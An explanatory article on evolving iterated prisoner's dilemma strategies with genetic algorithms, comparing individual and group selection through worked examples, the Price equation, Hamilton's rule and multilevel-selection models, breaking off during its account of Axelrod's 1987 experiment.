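# Group selection and individual selection in genetic algorithms for iterated games

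## Iterated games, genetic algorithms and levels of selection

An iterated game is one that the same players play many times, so each can react to what the other did earlier. A genetic algorithm is a computer search method that imitates biological evolution. It scores a population of candidate solutions, keeps the better ones, and makes new candidates by recombining and randomly altering them. Since the 1980s researchers have used genetic algorithms to evolve strategies for iterated games, mostly to find out how cooperation can spread among players who gain by cheating one another. In most of this work a strategy's survival depends on its own score, but in some it depends on the score of its group, which can greatly change how much cooperation evolves.

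### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

Most of these studies use the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried out on a couple of colleagues in 1950. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) labels a player's payoffs R (the reward) if both cooperate, P (the punishment) if both defect, T (the temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0, which Melanie Mitchell's *Genetic Algorithms* (1995) adapts from the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

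| Your payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 (R) | 0 (S) |
| You defect | 5 (T) | 1 (P) |

Defection has the higher payoff in both columns, 5 against 3 and 1 against 0. But if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Many writers also require R to be greater than the average of T and S, here 3 against 2.5, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.

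Repetition changes the problem because a player can now answer the partner's earlier moves. A strategy for the iterated game is a rule that gives the next move for every history the player can remember. Three strategies come up again and again. Always cooperate and always defect ignore the partner entirely. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and from then on copies the partner's last move. Over ten rounds, the row strategy earns the following against the column strategy:

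| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Over ten rounds, always defect scores 50 points against an unconditional cooperator but only 14 against tit for tat, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each. Biologists use the term direct reciprocity for cooperation that lasts because partners meet again and can answer defection with defection.

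Tit for tat sustains cooperation only if the partners are likely enough to meet again. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability p. A player who always cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner expects 3/(1 − p) points in total. A player who always defects expects 5 + p/(1 − p), which is less whenever p exceeds 1/2. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating scores 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected total of 5/(1 − p²). Steady cooperation beats this only when p exceeds 2/3. Even then, cooperation may not evolve. Where everyone always defects, a single player who cooperates does worse than the rest, so a population can stay at mutual defection however long its games last.

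In a game of known, fixed length, both players should defect in the last round, since nobody can punish them afterwards. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then can't earn them cooperation in the last, so they should defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Many of the simulations fix the length, at 151 rounds in Axelrod's case, but this argument barely applies to them because the evolving strategies remember only the last few moves. After a long run of cooperation, such a strategy remembers the same moves in round 20 as in round 151, so it cannot wait until the end to defect.

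### A strategy as a string of bits

Strategies in a genetic algorithm must be in a form that a program can cut up and rejoin. If 1 means cooperate, 0 means defect, and a player remembers only the partner's last move, a strategy can be written as a string of three bits. The first bit is an assumed earlier move by the partner, which the player replies to in the first round. The second bit is the reply to defection, and the third is the reply to cooperation.

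The string 101 encodes tit for tat. The player assumes that its partner has just cooperated (1), and answers defection with defection (0) and cooperation with cooperation (1). Always defect is 000. The eight possible strings produce six different ways of playing.

| String | First move | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Cooperate | Copies the partner's last move (tit for tat) |
| 001 | Defect | Copies the partner's last move |
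| 000 or 100 | Defect | Always defects |
| 111 or 011 | Cooperate | Always cooperates |
| 010 | Cooperate | Does the opposite of the partner's last move |
| 110 | Defect | Does the opposite of the partner's last move |

The first bit affects the opening move only through the reply bits. Strategy 100 opens with defection even though its first bit is 1, because the player assumes a cooperative partner and its reply to cooperation is 0.

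This is the shortest version of a scheme that Ladley, Wilkinson and Young (2013) used with a memory of three moves in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Business*. Three assumed moves and eight replies make 11 bits, or 2,048 possible strings. In *Evolving New Strategies*, Axelrod (1987) let each strategy respond to both players' moves over the last three rounds. One bit for each of the 64 possible histories and six for the assumed opening make 70 bits, or about 10²¹ strategies. A computer checking 100 of them a second since the beginning of the universe would have got through only about 4 percent, so a search method is needed. Conventions also vary between authors. The Stanford Encyclopedia, for instance, puts the first move first, then the reply to cooperation, then the reply to defection, which makes tit for tat 1, 1, 0.

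### One generation of a genetic algorithm

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, first described genetic algorithms in the 1960s. Each generation repeats the same steps, which a population of eight can illustrate. The eight players form two groups of four, and each plays ten rounds with every other member of its group. Group A contains two unconditional cooperators (111) and two unconditional defectors (000). Group B contains four tit-for-tat players (101).

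The players first play one another and are scored. In group A, each cooperator earns 30 from the other cooperator and nothing from the defectors. Each defector earns 50 from each cooperator and 10 from the other defector, for a total of 110. In group B, everyone earns 30 from each of three partners, for a total of 90.

In the selection step, the rule that Ladley and colleagues used for individuals lets the better half of the population reproduce. Here that half is both defectors and two of the four tit-for-tat players, who are tied, so the two are drawn at random. Other selection rules are less abrupt. Axelrod gave an average strategy one mating, a strategy one standard deviation above average two, and a strategy one standard deviation below average none. In *Evolving Strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the computer scientist Jennifer Golbeck makes the chance of reproducing proportional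 to the score. She lays the population out along a line, gives each strategy a segment proportional to its share of the total score, and picks points on the line at random.

The four selected strategies then pass unchanged into the next generation. This is copying, and it leaves four places to fill.

Crossover makes new strings from two selected parents. The program cuts both parents at the same randomly chosen point and joins the first part of one to the last part of the other. For example, suppose the parents are 000 and 101 and the cut falls after the first bit. Joining the first bit of 000 to the last two bits of 101 gives 001, a tit for tat that opens with defection, which neither parent plays. The remaining pieces give 100, the other encoding of always defect.

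The last step is mutation, a rare random change. Ladley and colleagues flipped one bit in a new strategy with a probability of 5 percent; Mitchell mentions 0.001 per bit as a typical rate. Flipping the first bit of tit for tat (101) gives 001, the same strategy that crossover produced. Flipping the middle bit gives always cooperate, and flipping the last gives always defect.

Small changes of this kind can greatly reduce payoffs. When 001 meets 101, one defects while the other cooperates, and they swap roles every round. Over ten rounds each earns 25, whereas two tit-for-tat players would have earned 30 each. When 001 meets another 001, both open with defection and keep defecting, so they earn 10 each. A population of reciprocators can therefore be highly cooperative or not cooperative at all, depending on the bit that sets the opening move.

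The new population then plays, and the cycle starts again. Mitchell gives 50 to 500 or more generations as typical for a run. Chance strongly affects the result of each run, so researchers do many runs and report averages.

### Selecting individuals and selecting groups

The example above used individual selection, in which each player's own score decided whether it reproduced. Under group selection, the score of the group as a whole decides. Ladley and colleagues add up the scores of all members, copy the higher-scoring half of the groups unchanged, and fill the remaining groups with offspring of players from the winning groups. They choose the parents at random, regardless of individual score.

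In the example, group A's total is 280 and group B's is 360, so group selection copies group B and discards group A, including the two defectors with the highest individual scores in the population. Every parent is now 101, and crossing 101 with 101 gives 101, so only mutation can bring defection back. Individual selection on the same scores would have filled half of the parent pool with defectors.

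The result depends heavily on how the players are grouped. If the same eight players are rearranged so that each group has one 111, one 000 and two 101s, both groups total 276 and group selection favors neither. Individual selection still favors the defectors, who score 78 against 69 for tit for tat. The rearrangement removes between-group variance, the degree to which groups differ in their share of cooperators, and the formal conditions for group selection depend on this variance.

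Nor does group selection remove every cheat. A defector in a winning group gets copied along with everyone else in it.

Multilevel selection acts simultaneously between individuals within groups and between groups. In group A, defectors outscore cooperators 110 to 30, while group A as a whole loses to group B. In *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology*, the biologists David Sloan Wilson and Edward O. Wilson (2008) describe the total evolutionary change in such cases as a vector with a within-group and a between-group component, which often point in opposite directions.

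The question is what evolves when only the scoring unit changes and the game, encoding, crossover and mutation stay the same. In practice, it is hard to change the scoring unit alone. Ladley and colleagues randomly reshuffle players into new groups after individual selection, but keep the winning groups together under group selection. Cooperators who have found each other therefore stay together under group selection and are scattered under individual selection, which may explain some of any difference in the results.

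In a genetic algorithm with group selection, the programmer makes groups reproduce according to their total scores. Groups in nature may grow, split or die out at different rates without any such rule, but their members keep competing with one another and moving between groups, and selection between groups has to be strong enough to matter despite this competition and movement. Some simulations also work this way, with no rule that rewards groups directly.

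### The idea in biology

Biologists have argued about group selection for well over a century. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin suggested that a tribe whose members were ready to help one another would defeat other tribes, even though its bravest members might leave few children. The founders of population genetics, Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright, accepted that this could happen but doubted that it mattered much. Many ecologists of the mid-twentieth century took it for granted that evolution works for the good of the group. The best known is V. C. Wynne-Edwards, who proposed in 1962 that animals limit their own numbers to avoid exhausting their food.

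John Maynard Smith in 1964 and George C. Williams in 1966 argued that selection between groups is nearly always too weak to overcome selection within them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* describes the central objection, which Richard Dawkins called "subversion from within". A single selfish mutant in a group of altruists benefits from their sacrifices without making any, so it leaves more offspring. Individuals also reproduce much faster than groups do, so the mutant's descendants can take over before the group loses to a better one. Kin selection, in which altruism spreads because it helps relatives who carry the same genes, and reciprocity became the standard explanations for altruism.

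Since the 1990s, group selection has returned under the name of multilevel selection. Wilson and Wilson argue that simplifications in the early models biased them against group selection, especially the assumption that groups differ only by chance in who joins them. Groups differ much more than this when individuals interact with neighbours and do not travel far. Ladley and colleagues similarly point out that the evidence for individual selection relied on an assumption of random mixing, which theories of group selection reject.

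The revival of group selection has not settled the matter. Most if not all of the newer models are mathematically equivalent to kin selection, so the two camps often describe the same process in different terms. The philosopher Samir Okasha thinks this explains much of the quarrel, and in *Altruism researchers must cooperate* (Okasha, 2010) he attributes the disputes mainly to methods. The older objection about the strength of group selection, however, concerns what happens in real populations. A programmer who copies whole groups makes selection between groups strong, so the simulation can show what strong group selection does to strategies but not whether it is common in nature.

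## Mathematical theory: when selection between groups outweighs selection within them

In the early 1970s, George Price derived an equation that splits evolutionary change into a part that happens between groups and a part that happens within them. Comparing the two parts shows whether selection between groups outweighs selection within them in any one generation.

### The Price equation for two levels

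Give every player a number x, which is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. The average of x in a group is then its share of cooperators. Let f be a player's fitness, the number of offspring it leaves. For a whole group g, write x_g for its share of cooperators and f_g for the average fitness of its members. If all groups are the same size and offspring play exactly as their parents did, then

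f̄ × Δx̄ = Cov(f_g, x_g) + Average over groups of Cov(f, x)

The left side is the change in the overall share of cooperators over one generation (Δx̄) times the average fitness of the whole population (f̄). Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low.

The between-group term, Cov(f_g, x_g), is positive if groups with a larger share of cooperators leave more offspring per member. It is zero if all groups have the same share of cooperators, no matter how much cooperation benefits a group. The within-group term measures whether cooperators leave more offspring than defectors in the same group, averaged over all groups. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, this term is negative unless every group consists entirely of one type, in which case it is zero.

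A fuller version of the equation adds a term for differences between offspring and their parents, which in a genetic algorithm come from crossover and mutation. The equation holds for any population, whatever causes the differences in fitness, so using it to make predictions requires specifying how cooperation affects fitness.

### Two groups of ten

The simplest model uses the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up c so that its partner gains b, and a defector does nothing. Let b = 3 and c = 1. Two groups have ten players each, and everyone plays each of their nine group-mates once. A player's fitness is 2 plus its average payoff per game. Group 1 starts with nine cooperators and group 2 with one.

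| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Fitness of a cooperator | 3.67 | 1 | |
| Fitness of a defector | 5 | 2.33 | |
| Offspring of cooperators | 33 | 1 | 34 |
| All offspring | 38 | 22 | 60 |
| Cooperators among offspring | 86.8% | 4.5% | 56.7% |

The cooperators' share falls from 90 to 86.8 percent in group 1 and from 10 to 4.5 percent in group 2. It still rises from 50 to 56.7 percent overall, because group 1 contributes 38 of the 60 offspring. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

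If one cooperator in group 1 trades places with a defector in group 2, the groups start with eight and two cooperators. Group 1 then leaves 36 offspring, 74.1 percent of them cooperators, and group 2 leaves 24, 11.1 percent of them cooperators. The overall share of cooperators falls to 48.9 percent. The payoffs and the total of ten cooperators are the same as before, but the groups differ less.

| Price equation | 9 and 1 cooperators | 8 and 2 cooperators |
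|---|---|---|
| Between-group term | +0.32 | +0.18 |
| Within-group term | −0.12 | −0.213 |
| Sum | +0.20 | −0.033 |
| Change in share (sum ÷ average fitness of 3) | +6.7 points | −1.1 points |

Each term is a payoff difference multiplied by a variance. A group's average fitness rises by b − c = 2 as its share of cooperators goes from none to all, so the between-group term is 2 times the variance between groups. Within a group of size n, a defector earns c + b/(n − 1) more than a cooperator. The defector saves the cost c and has one more cooperator among its group-mates, since a cooperator cannot be its own partner. Here the advantage is 1 + 3/9 = 1.33, so the within-group term is −1.33 times the average variance within groups.

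The total variance is 0.25 in both cases. When one group has nine cooperators and the other has one, 0.16 of the variance lies between the groups and 0.09 within them. When they have eight and two, 0.09 lies between the groups and 0.16 within them. Cooperation increases if more than 40 percent of the variance lies between groups.

Cooperators' gain in one generation need not last. If the two groups kept growing without splitting or exchanging members, defectors would eventually take over each group, and therefore the whole population. Cooperators can keep gaining only if some process keeps re-creating differences between groups.

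A genetic algorithm that copies whole groups removes selection within groups by design. Ladley and colleagues draw parents at random from the winning groups, so the within-group term is zero on average, and any tendency for cooperative groups to score higher is enough to raise cooperation. When they select individuals instead, reshuffling the groups leaves only chance differences between them.

### Hamilton's rule gives the same answer

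The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in the 1960s that natural selection favours an altruistic act if r × b > c, where r is the relatedness of giver and receiver. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes relatedness as the probability of sharing a gene, which is 1/2 for brothers and 1/8 for cousins. A more general definition, which doesn't require a family tree, is the share of cooperators among an average cooperator's partners minus their share among an average defector's partners.

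When one group has nine cooperators and the other has one, cooperators make up 80 percent of the average cooperator's partners and 20 percent of the average defector's, so r = 0.6. When the groups have eight and two, the figures are 64.4 and 35.6 percent, so r = 0.29. The threshold is c/b = 1/3, so Hamilton's rule correctly predicts that the share of cooperators rises in the first population and falls in the second.

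Hamilton's rule and the two-level Price equation agree exactly. With nine cooperators in one group and one in the other, rb − c = 0.8, the difference between the average fitness of all cooperators (3.4) and of all defectors (2.6). Multiplying 0.8 by the total variance of 0.25 gives 0.20, the sum of the two terms in the Price equation. Hamilton's rule compares cooperators with defectors across the whole population, while the Price equation sorts the same offspring by group before adding them up.

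### Groups that grow and split

The two groups in the example differed from the start. In a 2006 model by Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak, such differences arise by themselves. A population consists of m groups. Each player either helps others in its group or does not, and reproduces in proportion to its payoff. Offspring join the parent's group. When a group reaches its maximum size n, it usually loses a random member. Occasionally it splits in two instead, and another random group dies out, which keeps the number of groups constant. Only individuals reproduce in this model, but cooperative groups still multiply because they grow faster and so split more often.

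The result is a rule of great simplicity:

b/c > 1 + n/m

For 8 groups of at most 8 members, the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Having smaller groups, or more of them, lowers the required benefit.

The rule comes from following a single cooperator that appears among defectors. To take over the population, its descendants must first take over their own group, and the group must then displace all the others. If cooperation made no difference to fitness, these two steps would have probabilities 1/n and 1/m. Selection makes the first step less likely, by a fraction proportional to c(n − 1) + b, which is the defector's advantage within a group multiplied by n − 1. It makes the second step more likely, by a fraction proportional to (b − c)(m − 1). Cooperation is at an advantage if the gain exceeds the loss:

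(b − c)(m − 1) > c(n − 1) + b

This rearranges to the exact condition, b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2), which is nearly the same as the simple rule when there are many groups. For 8 groups of 8, the exact threshold is 2.33 rather than 2. With b = 3, c = 1 and groups of ten, the condition requires at least eight groups, so the two groups of the earlier example would never be enough in this model. Their favourable generation depended on an arrangement that growth and splitting would rarely produce.

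The calculation depends on assuming that selection is weak, meaning that payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, and that groups split so rarely that one type has taken over a group completely before it next splits. Under the rule, a cooperator is "at an advantage" if it is more likely to take over the population than a newcomer with no effect on fitness. In a population of 64, that newcomer's chance is 1/64, so a cooperator can be at an advantage and still be unlikely to take over.

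Migration makes things harder. If offspring sometimes move to another group, the rule becomes

b/c > 1 + n/m + z

where z is the probability of migrating divided by the probability that a full group splits. If the two are equally probable, the threshold for 8 groups of 8 rises from 2 to 3. A single migrant can undo a cooperative group, since a defector that arrives among cooperators will probably outbreed them before the group splits.

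In a genetic algorithm, all the parents usually reproduce at once and then disappear, so a model with separate generations is a closer match. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, analysed such a model and found the same inequality, with z replaced by 2n times the migration rate. For groups of ten, a migration rate of 5 percent adds 1 to the threshold. They expect the rule to hold for many kinds of life cycle, as long as groups compete at random.

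That last condition is important. *The cancellation effect at the group level*, a paper on models in which groups compete with their neighbours, points out that the existing models let every group compete equally with every other. If groups compete mostly with nearby groups, cooperative groups tend to have cooperative neighbours, which are harder to displace. A genetic algorithm that ranks all groups in one list makes every group compete with every other, which is more favourable to cooperation.

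### Reciprocity, and what a little assortment adds

Direct reciprocity has a rule of the same form. Write w for the chance that another round follows the present one. In the donation game, two tit-for-tat players then expect (b − c)/(1 − w) each, while a defector gets b once, so reciprocity pays if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, or

b/c > 1/w

Under the simple rule, 8 groups of 8 have a threshold of 2. Repetition gives the same threshold when w = 1/2, or two rounds per game on average. Even short repeated games have more rounds than that, so repetition looks like a much easier way to get cooperation than competition between groups.

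Traulsen and Nowak's rule, however, concerns a lone cooperator among defectors, whereas the reciprocity rule gives the condition for a population already playing tit for tat to resist defectors. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors still loses c in every game, no matter how large w is.

Assortment, a tendency of like to meet like, changes that. Suppose a rare tit-for-tat player meets its own kind with probability r and a defector otherwise. Its expected payoff is r(b − c)/(1 − w) − (1 − r)c, while defectors who meet defectors get 0. Tit for tat can spread from rarity if

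r > c(1 − w)/(b − wc)

With b = 3, c = 1 and a game of one round (w = 0), this is Hamilton's threshold of 1/3. The threshold falls to 0.2 if games last two rounds on average, and to below 0.05 if they last ten, because one long game with another tit-for-tat player can make up for a tit-for-tat player's losses in many encounters with defectors.

Van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012), in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, studied this combination with a wider range of strategies than tit for tat and always defect. They allowed as a mutant any strategy that can be played by a finite state automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. With reciprocity alone, the population swung endlessly between cooperation and defection, and defected considerably more often than it cooperated, because mutants that did equally well against the current strategy could spread and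 allow others to invade. When they added a small amount of assortment to repeated games, selection favoured high levels of cooperation through conditional strategies.

Ladley and colleagues keep winning groups together, which also creates assortment. Under this theory, assortment could account for much of any gain in an iterated game. To separate its effect from that of group selection, an experimenter would have to select individuals by their own scores while keeping their groups intact.

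### The threshold strength of competition between groups

Traulsen and Nowak ask whether one type takes over. Other models track how many groups there are of each composition, from all defectors to all cooperators. In the first of these, by Shishi Luo, defectors reproduce faster than cooperators by a fixed amount, and groups multiply in proportion to their share of cooperators. Cooney (2018), in *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games*, replaced these fixed advantages with payoffs from a game. Individuals reproduce according to their own payoffs and their offspring replace random members of their group, while groups copy themselves at a rate that depends on their members' average payoff and each copy replaces a random group.

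With very many very large groups, chance averages out and a single equation describes the population. Let x be a group's share of cooperators, and f(t, x) the density of groups with that share at time t. Two processes change the density:

- Within groups, x changes at the rate x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D), where π_C and π_D are the payoffs of cooperators and defectors in that group. In a prisoner's dilemma this is always negative between 0 and 1, so every mixed group drifts towards defection.
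- Between groups, the density at x grows or shrinks at the rate λ(G(x) − Ḡ), where G(x) is the average payoff in such a group and Ḡ is the average over all groups.

The number λ measures how strong competition between groups is relative to competition within them. Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, give the strength at which cooperation begins to survive:

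λ* = θ × (π_D(1) − π_C(1)) / (G(1) − G(0))

The numerator is the gain to a lone defector in a group of cooperators, and the denominator is the advantage of an all-cooperator group over an all-defector group. For the donation game, the fraction is c/(b − c), which equals 1/2 when b = 3 and c = 1. For the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1.

The quantity θ measures how scarce highly cooperative groups are at the start. In a standard family of starting distributions, the fraction of groups with more than 90 percent cooperators is 0.1^θ, which is 10 percent if θ = 1 and 1 percent if θ = 2. The required strength of selection between groups doubles from the first case to the second.

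Below the threshold, defectors take over every group. Above it, the population settles into a steady mixture of groups in which the average payoff is G(1) − (θ/λ)(π_D(1) − π_C(1)). In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, the threshold is λ = 0.5. In the long run, 50 percent of players cooperate at λ = 1, 75 percent at λ = 2 and 90 percent at λ = 5.

The dependence on θ shows a limitation of modelling groups as infinitely large. If no group starts close to full cooperation, none ever gets there, because the share of cooperators within a group only falls and copying a group creates no new mixtures. Cooperation then dies out however strong the competition between groups. In small groups, chance and mutation can produce new all-cooperator groups, so the thresholds don't apply directly to a genetic algorithm with four or ten players per group. The trade-off they describe, between a defector's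 gain and a cooperative group's advantage, applies much better.

### When the best group is a mixture

It would be natural to expect very strong competition between groups to produce whatever composition is best for a group. For some games it doesn't. In the usual payoffs, lower the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 2, leaving 5, 2, 1 and 0. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a cooperator and a defector now earn 5 between them while two cooperators earn 4. The average payoff in a group with a share x of cooperators is

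G(x) = 1 + 3x − 2x²

A group's average payoff peaks at x = 0.75, where it is 2.125, compared with 2 in a group of only cooperators. But as λ grows without limit, the population gathers at x = 0.5, where the average payoff is exactly 2. Cooney and colleagues call this effect the shadow of lower-level selection. The population's average payoff can never exceed that of a group of pure cooperators, even if some mixed groups could earn more.

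Selection within groups lowers the share of cooperators in every mixed group. A group with 75 percent cooperators used to have a higher share, so the population must keep replacing such groups from groups made up almost entirely of cooperators. In the steady state, the payoff of these nearly all-cooperator groups determines how fast they reproduce, and that rate limits the average payoff of all groups.

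In the extreme case, mutual cooperation pays no more than mutual defection. With payoffs T = 5, R = 1, P = 1 and S = 0, for example, a group does best when half its members cooperate. Its members then earn 1.75 on average, compared with 1 if all cooperate or all defect. Cooney found that no amount of competition between groups can sustain any cooperation in this case.

The same tension limits how much cooperation is useful. Cooney and colleagues consider players who choose a level of effort, where each player's payoff is the partner's effort times (a − own effort). If everyone makes the same effort, a/2 gives the highest payoff. Cooperators who make less effort than this earn less as a group, but they also leave defectors less to gain. Let a = 10, let defectors make no effort, and set λ = θ. Cooperators who make the ideal effort of 5 don't survive, because their threshold is exactly θ. Cooperators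 who make an effort of 2.5 do survive, and the population earns 12.5 on average, compared with 25 if everyone made the ideal effort.

Mixtures of cooperators and free riders can do better in other kinds of game. In *Beneficial laggards*, Boza and Számadó modelled a public good that a group obtains once enough members contribute. Cooperators and free riders coexisted stably, and the free riders helped the group avoid overinvesting. A player whose contribution secures the good may gain by contributing, so individual incentives do not always favour defection. In *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation*, another two-level model, cheaters can even be essential to the cooperators' long-term survival.

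### Combining mechanisms

Competition between groups and reciprocity within them both favour cooperation. Cooney (2019), in *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation*, studied the effect of combining group competition with assortment, concern for the partner's payoff, direct reciprocity, and indirect reciprocity, in which players act on a partner's reputation. Each of these mechanisms lowered the strength of group competition that cooperation needs and raised the average payoff.

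The formulas in the 2022 paper show how large the effect can be. The table gives the benefit-to-cost ratio that a donation game must exceed, first with selection only between individuals and then with competition between groups as well, for λ = θ.

| How players interact within a group | Individual selection only | With competition between groups |
|---|---|---|
| At random | No ratio is enough | 2 |
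| With their own type in 1/4 of encounters, otherwise at random | 4 | 1.6 |
| Recognizing defectors 1/4 of the time and defecting against them | 4 | 1.6 |
| Giving the partner's payoff 1/4 as much weight as their own | 4 | 1.5 |
| In a network with 4 neighbours each, where neighbours compete to fill a dead player's place | 4 | 1.86 |
| In a network with 4 neighbours each, where offspring replace a random neighbour | No ratio is enough | 3 |

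If b/c is 1.8, for example, group competition of this strength and assortment at this level can together sustain cooperation, but neither can do so alone.

Direct reciprocity follows the same pattern. Suppose cooperators play tit for tat, b = 3, c = 1, and another round follows with probability 1/4, which is below the 1/3 required for reciprocity alone to sustain cooperation. Repetition still raises the payoff of an all-cooperator group from 2 to 2.67 per game and reduces a lone defector's advantage in such a group from 1 to 0.33. The threshold λ* therefore falls from 0.5θ to 0.125θ.

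Networks are the exception, since the arrangement in the last row makes cooperation harder than random interaction does. When neighbours compete for an empty place, a network helps cooperation only if each player has more than 2λ/θ neighbours. The fewest possible neighbours are best for cooperation when selection acts only between individuals, but an intermediate number can be best when competition between groups is strong. A structure that helps cooperation under one kind of selection may therefore hinder it under another.

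Reciprocity also fails to produce the best mix of cooperators and defectors in games where a mixed group does best. Cooney found that in these games, strong group competition combined with assortment or either form of reciprocity pushes groups towards as much cooperation as possible, which is more than is best for them. Only concern for the partner's payoff removed the problem, in the limit where players value their partner's payoff as much as their own.

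### Is group selection kin selection under another name?

Nowak lists group selection and kin selection as separate mechanisms, and Traulsen and Nowak suggested that their rule would be hard to derive with the usual methods of kin selection. In response, Lehmann and colleagues derived the rule from kin selection.

Lehmann and colleagues divided the process in two. In the short run, between one split or migration and the next, members of a group compete only with one another, and helping just lowers the helper's fitness. In the long run, one type has taken over each group by the time it splits. All of its members then descend from one ancestor, so relatedness within the group is 1, and helping group-mates means helping copies of oneself. When Lehmann and colleagues added the two effects, weighting benefits to others by relatedness, they got exactly Traulsen and Nowak's inequality. They wrote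 that calling this a new mechanism would "only bring confusion".

They also explained why cooperation does so well in the model. In many populations, relatives who help one another also compete for the same food or space, and this competition can cancel the benefit. When whole groups compete across the population, helping one's group-mates doesn't take anything from other relatives. In kin selection terms, this is the main effect of making groups compete in an experiment.

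*Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, which applies the Price equation to bacteria, also treats kin selection and modern group selection as equivalent. It criticizes only those explanations in microbiology that cite the success of cooperative groups but omit that cooperators become less frequent within them.

Critics of kin selection have tried to show that the equivalence breaks down. In 2010 Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson argued in *Nature* that kin selection theory works only under narrow assumptions, and in 2011 137 biologists signed a reply rejecting this. In 2014 Matthijs van Veelen, Shishi Luo and Burton Simon analysed a version of Luo's model. They argued that kin selection could predict the model's outcome correctly only if the definition of relatedness changed with every change in the parameters, and that it could not recover the path the population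 takes to that outcome.

The disagreement is sharpest for games in which the effects of cooperation do not simply add up. The usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs are such a game. Subtract 1 from each, which changes no comparison, and they become a donation game with b = 4 and c = 1 in which two cooperators each lose a further 1. With relatedness r and a share x of cooperators, cooperation then spreads if

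r > (1 + x)/(3 + x)

The required relatedness is 1/3 when cooperators are rare and approaches 1/2 as they become common, so no fixed values of b and c give a single threshold.

Defenders of Hamilton's rule reply that b and c should be average effects, estimated afresh for each state of the population, and that the rule then always holds. Critics object that the rule then only summarizes what has happened and has little power to predict. Van Veelen's *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025) proposes a resolution by deriving a family of rules. The familiar rule covers effects that add up, and longer rules have extra terms for effects that don't.

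Calling the process group selection or individual selection makes very little difference to a simulation. The program determines who reproduces, and both accounts count the same offspring, so they must give the same result. When a game's effects are not additive, calculating with the full payoff table is safer than using b and c.

### Reciprocating pairs as groups of two

The dispute also covers direct reciprocity, which most biologists attribute to individual advantage. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that two players in a repeated game form a group, and that tit for tat succeeds by group selection.

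The ten-round scores from the previous section show how selection between groups can outweigh selection within them. Tit for tat never outscores its partner. If half the population plays tit for tat, half always defects, and pairs form at random, a quarter of the pairs contain two tit-for-tat players, who earn 30 each, and a quarter contain two defectors, who earn 10 each. In the mixed pairs, the defector earns 14 and the tit-for-tat player 9. Applying the Price equation with pairs as groups gives a between-pair term of +2.5 and a within-pair term of −0.625. If offspring are proportional to scores, the share of tit for tat rises from 50 to 61.9 percent.

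The usual account reaches the same figure without mentioning groups. Averaged over its partners, tit for tat earns 19.5 and always defect earns 12, so tit for tat spreads. Sober and Wilson call this averaging a fallacy when someone uses it to show that group selection is absent, because averaging over groups hides any selection between them. The opposite objection is that a pair that meets for one game and then dissolves has no offspring of its own, and that calling it a group makes the term so broad that nearly all social evolution counts as group selection.

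Both sides can agree on why tit for tat works here. Pairing is random, so reciprocators and defectors meet reciprocators equally often, and relatedness is zero. But a reciprocator's moves depend on its partner's earlier moves. Over ten rounds, a reciprocator receives an average of five cooperative moves, while a defector receives 0.5. *Pathways to social evolution* (2012) treats such responsiveness to a partner's behaviour as distinct from relatedness.

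Under Sober and Wilson's reading, a genetic algorithm that selects individuals in an iterated game already includes selection between pairs, and scoring larger groups adds another level above that. Under the usual reading, group selection begins only with the larger groups. Both readings lead to the same predicted scores, and under both, selection between larger groups matters less when games are longer.

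## Genetic algorithms that select individuals

When a genetic algorithm selects strategies only by their own scores, cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma usually evolves but tends to break down in long runs. Cooperation evolved in Axelrod's 1987 experiment, the first of its kind, which lasted 50 generations. The breakdowns became clear when other researchers ran their programs for thousands of generations.

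### Axelrod's experiment

Axelrod had earlier held two tournaments for computer programs that played the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat, which the game theorist Anatol Rapoport entered, won both. The second tournament had 62 entries, and Axelrod found that programs' results against eight of them explained 98 percent of the variance in overall scores. He used those eight as the fixed opponents for the evolving strategies.

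Each run started with 20 random strings of 70 bits. In every generation each string played 151 rounds against each of the eight opponents, and its fitness was a weighted average of the eight scores. The offspring then underwent an average of one crossover and half a mutation per string. Axelrod did 40 runs.

In most runs the median strategy ended up scoring about as well as tit for tat, and 95 percent of its moves were the ones tit for tat would have made. Nearly all the evolved strategies kept cooperating after three rounds of mutual cooperation, answered an unexpected defection with defection, resumed cooperating once the partner did, and kept defecting after three rounds of mutual defection.

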